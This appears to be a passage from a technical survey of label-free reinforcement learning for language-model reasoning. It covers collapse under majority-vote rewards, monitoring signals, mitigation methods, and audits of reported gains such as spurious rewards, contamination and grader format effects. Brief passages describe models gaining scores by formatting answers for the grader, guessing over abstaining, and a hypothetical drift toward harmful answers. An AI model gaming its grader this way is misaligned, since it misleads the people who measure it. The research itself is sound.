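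Whether the 1% threshold detects collapse also depends on the training questions. If a model answers 1 to everything and 2.4% of the gold answers are 1, its reward accuracy stays at 2.4%, above the threshold. A model that settles on a different wrong answer for each of many questions could also stay above 1% if it gets a few others right.

A version without labels could record the step at which one answer makes up, say, 90% of the responses to different questions. It would detect the collapse to 1, but someone would still have to check whether it also predicts gains from RLVR.

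### What to monitor during training

The vote reward can't be used to detect collapse, because it rises in both good and bad runs. The most informative signal that doesn't require labels is how often the same answer appears on different questions. Rollouts for one question should agree more as training proceeds, but answers to unrelated questions should remain different. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the number of distinct answers fell steadily under majority voting and stayed much higher with gold labels.

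A practical procedure is:

1. Set aside about 200 questions that the model won't train on, and get gold labels for them. This is the labeled probe.
2. Before training, record the model's accuracy on the probe, its most common final answers, its average response length, its token entropy and the share of responses with an extractable answer.
3. Repeat these measurements every 10 steps or so, and save a checkpoint each time. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, so checking every 50 steps would have been too late.
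4. If the most common answer's share across questions rises well above its starting value, pause the run and read some responses.
5. If accuracy on the probe falls at several checks in a row, stop and return to the best checkpoint.

Each signal can miss some failures:

| Signal | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer's share across questions | A steady rise | A different wrong answer to each question |
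| Distinct answers per batch | A steady fall | Balanced answers that follow an arbitrary pattern |
| Token entropy | A sudden change in either direction | Slow decline, since entropy also falls in healthy runs |
| Response length | Very short or repetitive responses | Sound reasoning followed by a fixed answer |
| KL divergence | A sudden jump | Changes to only a few answer tokens |
| Accuracy on the labeled probe | A repeated fall | Small losses, and failures on types of question it doesn't include |

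Entropy is especially hard to interpret. He et al. saw it fall faster with votes than with gold labels, while the collapsed model in Shafayat et al. wrote nearly random text, which has high entropy. KL divergence can mislead too. It jumped in the SRT run but stayed low when the model in Ye et al. collapsed, because the reasoning had barely changed. Measuring KL divergence separately on the answer tokens would make that kind of collapse easier to see.

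Calculating the top answer's share separately for each type of question also helps detect collapse. The vision-language model answered 0 to all 49 questions about age gaps, but this would have barely changed the top answer's share across all questions.

Only the labeled probe can detect a model that gives varied but wrong answers, as Ding's network did with the entropy bonus. The probe can be small. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 questions, and used it to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on their other test sets was close to its best at the stopping step chosen with the probe, so the probe doesn't have to match the final test exactly.

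A probe of this size can't measure small changes, however. With one response to each of 174 questions and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. The probe would clearly show a fall from 44% to 2%, but it could easily miss a loss of two points. Using the same questions at every check and sampling several responses to each makes smaller changes easier to detect.

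## Methods that delay or prevent collapse

Researchers have tried several ways to interrupt the cycle in which a model learns from votes on its own answers. Some methods take the vote over another model's answers or over answers to a reworded version of the question. Others limit what the vote can change, reward varied reasoning, or test the winning answer.

A stable accuracy curve from a short run is weak evidence that a method prevents collapse. He and colleagues delayed collapse to about 68,000 question uses just by tuning ordinary majority voting. Question uses are the number of questions times the number of passes through them, and they measure run length better than updates do because batch sizes differ. Claims of stability are most convincing when ordinary majority voting collapses in the same experiment.

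### Votes from a paraphrase or a slower copy

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to separate the pseudo-label from the rollouts it rewards. In the first, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every training question. The policy answers each wording eight times, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In the modulo problem, if 13 won the vote on the paraphrase, the two rollouts that answered 13 to the original would be rewarded, even though 4 won the vote there. This helps with mistakes that depend on the wording, but not with mistakes the model makes on both versions. A model that answers 1 to every question would still earn the full reward.

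In the second version, the majority vote comes from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each update,

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. Over 300 updates, this schedule leaves the starting model with more than a fifth of the weight in the teacher. A sudden change in the policy therefore takes a long time to affect the pseudo-labels.

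On MATH, the paraphrase and teacher versions both remained stable, while majority voting and two confidence rewards collapsed. On DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO-17k, the paraphrase version also collapsed, but the teacher version stayed stable for about 300 updates, or 38,000 question uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may allow more varied paraphrases.

The teacher can't update too slowly, though. When the team froze it, the accuracy of its pseudo-labels barely improved, and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.4% on GSM8K instead of 94.0%. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that old votes weaken the update. A teacher that updates very quickly would also be a problem, because its votes would be almost the same as the policy's own.

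Results from other teams are less favourable. Ye and colleagues trained the paraphrase version for ten passes through MATH, and it eventually degenerated into high-entropy output, so the paraphrases only delayed the failure on that dataset. Across nine experiments by three other teams, Co-rewarding had higher average accuracy than majority voting in three and lower in six, with differences from +2.1 to −1.8 points. For one team, this count includes only mathematics. Some of these comparisons used the best checkpoint from before voting collapsed, so they don't measure any advantage Co-rewarding has in stability.

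The teacher also has to generate its own rollouts. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, measured 245 seconds per update with the teacher and 192 with majority voting on Qwen3-8B-Base. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the times were 427 and 254 seconds.

### Two models that label for each other

Co-RL, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, trains two separate models at once. Both answer the same question, and each model's majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other. A model therefore can't reinforce a mistake just by repeating it.

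To analyse this, the team considers a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. If models A and B give the correct answer with probabilities p_A and p_B, then A changes at the rate

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) × (2V(p_B) − 1)

where V(p_B) is the chance that B's majority answer is correct and q is always positive. B follows the same equation with the roles reversed. With equal learning rates, both models converge on the correct answer if p_A + p_B is above 1, and on the wrong one if it is below 1.

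| p_A | p_B | Each model uses its own votes | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

The paper emphasizes cases like the first row, where a confident, correct model leads the other to the right answer. The second row shows that a poor partner can also keep a model from learning an answer it would have learned alone. Co-RL works best when the models make different mistakes and at least one of them is usually right.

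Two models give more varied answers when they come from different families. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29–31% of problems in mixed-family pairs and on 19–25% in pairs of two copies of the same model. By the end of training, the two models' majority answers matched on 68.4% of problems for mixed pairs and 79.8% for pairs from one family. Paraphrasing the questions for one model in a mixed pair lowered agreement to 60.4%. Across 12 runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL (r = 0.88).

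The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The Co-RL runs used mixed families and paraphrases.

| Model | No training | TTRL | Co-RL | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

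Co-RL beat training on gold labels for all four models, but this is weak evidence that it is better than supervised training. Each gold-label run trained one model without a partner to learn from. For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole lead came from GPQA, where the untrained model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The partner model doesn't have to be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained together with Qwen2.5-3B, but only 55.8% when the smaller model served as a fixed teacher. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model from another family.

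Co-RL stayed stable in runs where TTRL collapsed. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than they did with TTRL. However, the theory includes a stable state in which both models are wrong, so a shared mistake could still take over later. Training two models also doubles the computation, but Co-RL pairs scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than the same pairs trained separately with TTRL and combined by voting at test time.

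### Keeping the reward away from the answer tokens

A model can increase agreement by making a popular answer more likely without changing its reasoning. Outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) blocks this shortcut by leaving the answer tokens out of the reward update. Ye and colleagues maximize

J = E[(1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ × min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL]

G is the number of rollouts, Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of its token t. The clipping limit ε and the KL penalty work as in GRPO. The mask mᵢₜ is 0 for tokens inside the answer box and 1 for all others.

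Masking targets the collapse in which a model reasons correctly but then gives the same fixed answer to every question. It doesn't correct a wrong majority. In the eight-rollout example, the five rollouts that answered 4 still get positive advantages, so the update still reinforces the reasoning that led to 4, though it doesn't directly reinforce the boxed "4".

The full method also makes the vote more reliable. Each rollout's reward is its answer's share of the vote, as in EMPO, plus one point if the program can extract an answer. The method adds votes quickly by having the model read the rollouts in pairs and immediately write a final answer for each pair. Eight rollouts make 56 ordered pairs, so the vote counts 64 answers. Sampling 64 complete rollouts took 272 seconds per update, compared with 75 seconds for this method, and gave a lower average score.

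These are average accuracies in percent on nine benchmarks:

| Model | No training | Majority voting | OM-GRPO | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.25 | 43.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.96 | 32.64 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.21 | 31.53 |

The majority-voting scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Identifying that checkpoint requires labels, so OM-GRPO's advantage would probably be larger in practice.

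There is good evidence that masking itself prevents collapse. Removing the mask while keeping the rest of the method made training collapse again. When answer tokens received 25% of their normal update, training stayed stable. It slowly got worse at 50% and collapsed quickly at 75%.

OM-GRPO remained stable for ten passes through MATH (about 580 updates, or 75,000 questions counting repeats), while majority voting collapsed. On the stronger Qwen3-14B-Base, it finished at 80.3%, compared with 75.1% for majority voting. It also preserved more alternative answers in test-time training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved an average of 44.0% of problems at least once in several attempts after training with OM-GRPO, compared with 37.0% after majority voting.

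The paper also proves that masking prevents this collapse, assuming that a model can force agreement only by changing a large part of its reasoning. But a model could learn to write "so the answer is 1" just before the box, which changes only a few unmasked tokens. The team saw no sign of this in its runs, but longer training might produce it.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method took 59 seconds per update, compared with 38 for majority voting. Nearly all the extra time went into the pairwise comparisons, so masking alone adds almost no time.

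### Giving unreliable rollouts less weight

SpeCal keeps the majority vote but changes how strongly each group and each rollout affects the update. It uses the model's hidden states, the activations the model computes as it writes. Tang and colleagues average these activations over each response to get one vector per rollout.

For each group, they measure m, the amount by which the vectors differ from their average, and the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions these differences cover. Dividing the effective rank by its maximum (7 for eight rollouts) gives η. The group's weight is then

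w = m × exp(−(η − 0.45)² / (2 × 0.25²))

Among groups with the same m, one that varies in only one direction gets 47% of the maximum weight, and one that varies equally in all seven directions gets 9%. Groups between these extremes can get more weight, on the theory that their responses are varied but still related. Within each group, a second weight is higher for rollouts whose differences from the average follow patterns in the other seven rollouts.

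Both weights are positive, so they can't change the sign of an advantage. If the vote picks 4 when the correct answer is 13, the update still favours 4, though perhaps less strongly. A rare correct solution may also look unusual and receive less weight. Tang and colleagues don't claim that these patterns in the hidden states measure correctness.

SpeCal raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 45.6%, compared with 42.7% for TTRL and 46.7% for training with gold labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 50.3% with SpeCal, 47.9% with TTRL and 51.1% with gold labels. SpeCal took 3% more time per update than TTRL on the Qwen model and 1% less on the Llama model.

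The runs lasted 500 updates, or 64,000 questions, counting repeats. TTRL also scored far above the starting models, so these results show that SpeCal improves accuracy but not that it prevents collapse.

### Rewarding different ways to reach an answer

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents EVOL-RL, a method intended to limit the loss of alternative answers by favouring responses whose reasoning differs from the others.

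EVOL-RL turns each response's reasoning into an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and compares the vectors. A response gets a higher novelty score if it differs from others on the same side of the vote and has no near-duplicate. After scaling this score to u, between 0 and 1, the reward is:

- 0.5 + 0.5u for a majority answer
- −1 + 0.5u for a minority answer
- −1 for a response without a valid answer

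Even the least novel majority response therefore always gets a higher reward than the most novel minority response. FREIA, by contrast, can reward a rare answer more than the majority answer.

Suppose the novelty scores in the eight-rollout example are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote. The five rollouts that answered 4 get advantages from +0.42 to +1.08, and the other three get −1.58 to −0.92. The two correct answers still lose probability, but rollouts in the wrong majority are no longer rewarded equally, and those with more novel reasoning get larger advantages. EVOL-RL also still gives a training signal when all eight answers agree, as long as their reasoning differs.

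An entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit also help keep responses varied. The bonus discourages the model from becoming too certain of each token, and the higher limit lets a rare, highly rewarded response gain more probability in one update.

Qwen3-4B-Base shows the effect clearly. After TTRL on AIME 2024, it scored 16.7% on those questions with either one attempt or 16, so extra attempts no longer solved any more problems. With EVOL-RL, it scored 20.6% with one attempt and 40.9% with 16. On AIME 2025, which it hadn't trained on, the results were:

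| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The novelty reward explains only part of this. Pass@16 on AIME 2025 fell to 37.4% without the novelty reward, to 27.8% without the entropy bonus, and to 31.1% with the normal clipping limit restored.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a small reward for variety preserves every correct line of reasoning, but they assume that the reward already identifies correct answers. When the reward comes from votes, encouraging variety can also preserve several lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer. The experiments show that EVOL-RL prevents much of the loss of alternative answers, but they provide less evidence about whether it prevents a model from collapsing to one answer for every question. EVOL-RL also has to compute an embedding for every rollout.

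### Checking the winning answer

All the methods above can still reward a wrong answer that wins the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* runs code to check a consensus answer before accepting it. Writing and running the code takes extra computation, and the method only suits questions that code can test. If the policy writes the code itself, a misunderstanding of the question can affect both the answer and the check.

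CoVerRL, another method from 2026, trains the model to verify answers as well as produce them. This could extend checking to questions that code can't test, but it requires generating verifications and training on them. The verifier may also share the solver's mistakes, and models without verification training missed most of their own errors on OlympiadBench. Training could help them catch more, but without gold labels or an outside check, the verifier's training signal also has to come from the model.

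### Choosing a method

If a program can test the answers, using one is the best starting point, because none of the other methods can reliably correct a wrong majority. Otherwise, masking the answer tokens is a sensible first choice, since it takes little compute and prevented collapse in a controlled comparison. Co-RL is worth considering when two models from different families are available and the budget allows for training both. EVOL-RL suits uses in which the model will attempt each question several times.

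| Method | Problem it addresses | Extra cost compared with voting | Evidence on collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OM-GRPO | A fixed answer after sound reasoning | Almost none for the mask, 57% more time for the full method | None in about 580 updates, while voting collapsed |
| Co-rewarding, teacher | Labels that change as fast as the policy | 28% to 68% more time | None in about 300 updates, while voting collapsed |
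| Co-rewarding, paraphrases | Mistakes that depend on wording | Rewriting, plus rollouts for both wordings | Delayed on MATH, but occurred on DAPO-14k |
| Co-RL | Mistakes that only one model makes | Training a second model | None by the end of runs in which TTRL collapsed |
| SpeCal | Unreliable groups and unusual rollouts | Up to 3% more time | Better accuracy after 500 updates, but no test of collapse |
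| EVOL-RL | Loss of alternative answers | An embedding for every rollout | Higher pass@16 than TTRL, but little evidence on collapse to one answer |

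## Testing whether a reported gain is real

A benchmark score can rise after label-free training for reasons unrelated to the votes or confidence scores used as the reward. The model may have learned to put its answer where the grading program checks for it, or it may have recalled solutions from its pretraining data. Most of these explanations are fairly easy to test, and many of the tests apply equally to RLVR.

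### Train the same model on a meaningless reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems, changing only the reward between runs. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows its gain after 300 steps with each reward.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
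| Votes | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 samples | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin toss regardless of the answer, produced almost three quarters of the gain from gold labels. Voting gained only 5.7 points more than random rewards and 3 points more than deliberately wrong labels. The 3-point difference is 15 problems and could be due to chance.

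OLMo2-7B, by contrast, improved significantly only with gold labels, and the meaningless rewards generally left Llama models' scores flat or lowered them. TTRL often failed to help models outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues did report a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so voting can work on other models. Still, a gain shown only on Qwen2.5 is weak evidence for a method.

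Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

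It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping of changes in token probabilities. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.50 reaches the limit at 0.60. A token at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely gain probability on balance.

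Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Shao and colleagues also found that performance in runs without clipping rose or fell by chance, so a random-reward control needs several seeds.

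Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models lose less from random rewards. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, they define the damage as the push towards correct rollouts that gold labels would have given, minus the push that random rewards gave. On average the damage is

n(G − n)/G

The average damage shrinks as a strong model gets more rollouts right, which may explain why its training is steadier. But it doesn't explain an improvement, because the average damage equals the entire push that gold labels would give correct rollouts, so random rewards give them no push on average. The formula is also symmetric, so 2 correct rollouts out of 8 give the same damage as 6 out of 8.

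In their experiments, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards, before training without clipping became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when they trained it on harder AIME problems. Switching to Llama therefore cannot replace the control, which has to use the same model and training questions as the method being tested.

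### Use questions the model can't have seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
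| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. Many of these problems were evidently in its pretraining data. Qwen3 models showed similar memorization, so switching to a newer Qwen model doesn't solve this.

The best-known label-free gains appeared on the benchmarks with the most memorization, and gains on newer questions are smaller. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 when trained with random or incorrect labels. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data, every reward except gold labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the largest of these gains equals little more than one problem.

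To remove memorization altogether, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems at random. Each expression combines whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300, separately for 5-step and 10-step expressions. Exact answers were too rare to give a useful signal, so the reward depended on the distance between the model's answer a and the correct answer b:

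r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model answers 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75. An answer that is off by 10 still gets about 0.50, because the relative error is tiny.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that meaningless rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about label-free training, because the experiment didn't include ordinary majority votes. The TTRL results on AIME 2025 are more direct evidence that votes can help on new questions, although they cover only 30 problems.

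Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination explains the gains from random rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little although it was probably contaminated, which shows that memorized questions aren't enough by themselves to produce the gains. They also point out that the distilled Llama model improved, but this is weaker evidence because they measured the improvement on MATH-500, where they acknowledge that the model's base and teacher both show contamination.

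New questions should also differ in kind from the training set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions. A model can therefore do well on a held-out part of the same benchmark and still fail to generalize.

### Measure the starting model fairly

If a paper understates the untrained model's score, the gain from training looks larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, three of them about confidence rewards, against official results and standardized evaluations. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores for the untrained models. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when it was evaluated with proper settings.

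Shao and colleagues measured a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but another paper uses 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, Shao and colleagues' gains would be 6.5 points with random rewards, 12.2 with majority-vote rewards and 14.2 with gold labels. These figures may understate the gains, because better evaluation settings might also raise the trained models' scores. A fair comparison tests the model before and after training with the same prompt options, sampling temperature, token limit and grader.

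Changing the prompt alone can raise a model's score as much as training does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template greatly lowered the scores of Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. A fair comparison should report the untrained model's best score across several prompts.

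The program that grades the answers can also create an apparent gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example in which a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and its RLVR-trained version puts B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a grader that accepts only boxed answers credits only the second. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that grader and 9.8 points when the same responses were scored by a grader that accepted either form.

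Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, Lyu found an average gain of 22.5 points with graders from public code and 4.0 points with the more tolerant grader. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The share was 77% when language models read the responses independently. In mathematics, both the base and trained models boxed nearly all their answers, so graders that read only boxed answers produced almost no false gain. These models were trained with RLVR, but the same check works for label-free training and needs only the stored responses.

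For a label-free method, the comparison should also include the starting model's majority vote. Vakada and colleagues found that voting without training already gave Qwen2.5-7B most of TTRL's gain. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists such mismatches in computing budget among the main reasons to doubt reported RLVR gains.

### Check whether several attempts solve more problems

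Single-response accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems at all. Pass@k, the share of questions solved in at least one of k attempts, can reveal the loss. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one question in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

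Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find.

Later work complicates this conclusion in several ways:

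- **New problems can offset lost ones.** In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. A larger number stopped being solvable, so the total hid the gain.
- **Better steps can make long solutions possible.** *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. With 20 steps at 70% each, a solution succeeds 0.08% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds 12% of the time, even though no step is new.
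- **Losses can fall on the hardest solvable problems.** According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one.
- **Larger models may behave differently.** In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every k. Sampling settings also changed pass@k considerably.

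*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues about standard RLVR. It argues for adding outside structure, such as a curriculum, because a question with no correct rollouts leaves nothing to reinforce.

Pass@k can also be inflated by lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model eventually reached 100%. Random guessing would have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

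Chance also affects which problems look unsolvable. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second set of 256 attempts, it has a 40% chance of solving the problem without training. To show that training made new problems solvable, researchers therefore need to compare the trained model's results with a second set of attempts from the untrained model.

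Comparing whole pass@k curves takes a lot of data. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines one trained model whose curve visibly crossed its base model's. With 1,000 questions and 256 attempts at each, a statistical test had only a 21% chance of detecting the difference. Adding questions raises that chance much more than adding attempts, but reaching 80% would still take 8,000 questions, far more than the 30 in an AIME set.

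The dispute matters even more for majority voting, because a vote penalizes a rare correct rollout that gold labels would strongly reinforce. When Ye and colleagues applied vote-based test-time training to Qwen2.5-7B on AMC problems, average accuracy rose from 22.4% to 40.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 63.9% to 55.4%. Vote-based training could still help a model with long problems by improving individual steps, if it reinforces the right ones.

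Majority accuracy is also worth reporting. Wilson and colleagues found that vote labels and gold labels produced updates in nearly the same direction, but gold labels improved majority accuracy far more.

### Count the labels behind a label-free run

A method can leave gold labels out of the reward and still depend on them for other decisions.

| Decision | How labels can affect it | How to avoid using them |
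|---|---|---|
| When to stop | Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy | Fix the number of updates in advance |
| Settings and prompts | Keeping the combination with the highest score | Choose them on another task and leave them unchanged |
| Training questions | Keeping questions that the model sometimes gets right | Filter by agreement among responses |

Ye and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 labeled problems to choose the majority-voting checkpoints they reported. The incorrect-label reward in *Spurious Rewards* also required gold labels to identify the questions whose majority answer was wrong.

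Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score is worse, because it also favors checkpoints that scored well by luck. At 70% accuracy on MATH-500, the standard error is about 2 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score almost 4 points above the average. The real inflation is smaller because the checkpoints answer the same questions, but many claimed improvements are also smaller than 4 points. A paper should report how many labeled questions it used for any purpose, and both the final and the best checkpoint's scores.

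### Test what else changed

Training on mathematics can damage other skills. Ye and colleagues tested models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed 54.4% of the instructions before training, 50.2% after training with gold labels and 48.4% after training with votes. Training with self-certainty left its score almost unchanged at 54.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised the score from 40.6% to 42.7%, which is within the margin of error. The loss from voting on Llama is larger than the margin, but most of it also occurred with gold labels, so removing the labels isn't the main cause.

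Calibration needs a separate test. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Training on majority votes makes a model's responses agree more often whether or not they are right, so agreement, which users often treat as a measure of confidence, can become less reliable. After TTRL, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base got most AIME 2024 problems wrong and extra attempts didn't help, so its responses probably agreed on wrong answers. The simplest check is to compare the share of correct answers before and after training on questions where at least 90% of responses agree.

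*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also warns that RLVR can turn abstentions into confident answers. Majority voting creates a similar incentive to guess, since a response that admits uncertainty usually contains no answer to count and gets no reward. On benchmarks that score only accuracy, the extra guessing would look like an improvement.

Unsupervised reinforcement learning could make a model more or less safe. Suppose a system sorts responses to harmful requests into refusals and answers, and rewards the more common type. If the model refuses 70% of the time, training would make refusals more common. If an adversarial prompt lowers that rate to 40%, the same reward would reinforce harmful answers. This is a prediction from how voting works, not an experimental result. The risk is greatest when a deployed model trains on its users'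 prompts, because an attacker could then choose the training questions. Developers can test for this by running the same harmful and adversarial prompts before and after training, using a fixed grader other than the model itself.

### The size of the tested models

Most label-free experiments use small models. Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models with a published gain from reinforcement learning on votes. The 2022 PaLM experiment used a far larger model but no reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues, who used models with up to 14 billion parameters, list behaviour at much larger scales as an open question.

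It isn't clear how much the strongest current models rely on label-free rewards. DeepSeek-AI used answer keys and test cases for the reasoning part of DeepSeek-R1. Laboratories also spend large sums on expert-written tasks, which suggests that they still value labels, but they could be using label-free rewards as well. Results from small models are a poor guide to what label-free training would achieve in the strongest models, and the measurement errors may differ too. The format effect explained 82% of the gain in Lyu's 7-billion-parameter models but almost disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained differently.

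## Adding a small number of correct answers

A single labeled question can be enough for a large benchmark gain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran ordinary RLVR on one mathematics problem. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as with 1,209 labeled problems. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

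### What one label can do

The team filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each. The model soon solved the problem almost every time, but its scores on other questions kept improving. With the best example, the six-benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model's reasoning on the training problem eventually turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct solution, but its responses to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

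Another of the successful examples asks for a wind speed. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the gold label is 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so a majority vote would have chosen the more accurate answer. Training on the inaccurate label still worked, which suggests that the model learned very little mathematics from it.

Much of the gain from training on one example came from better formatting, and Qwen2.5-Math models also improve with random rewards. An entropy bonus alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. TTRL brought the same model to 73.0% without labels, although it trained on the test questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also improved with one example, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

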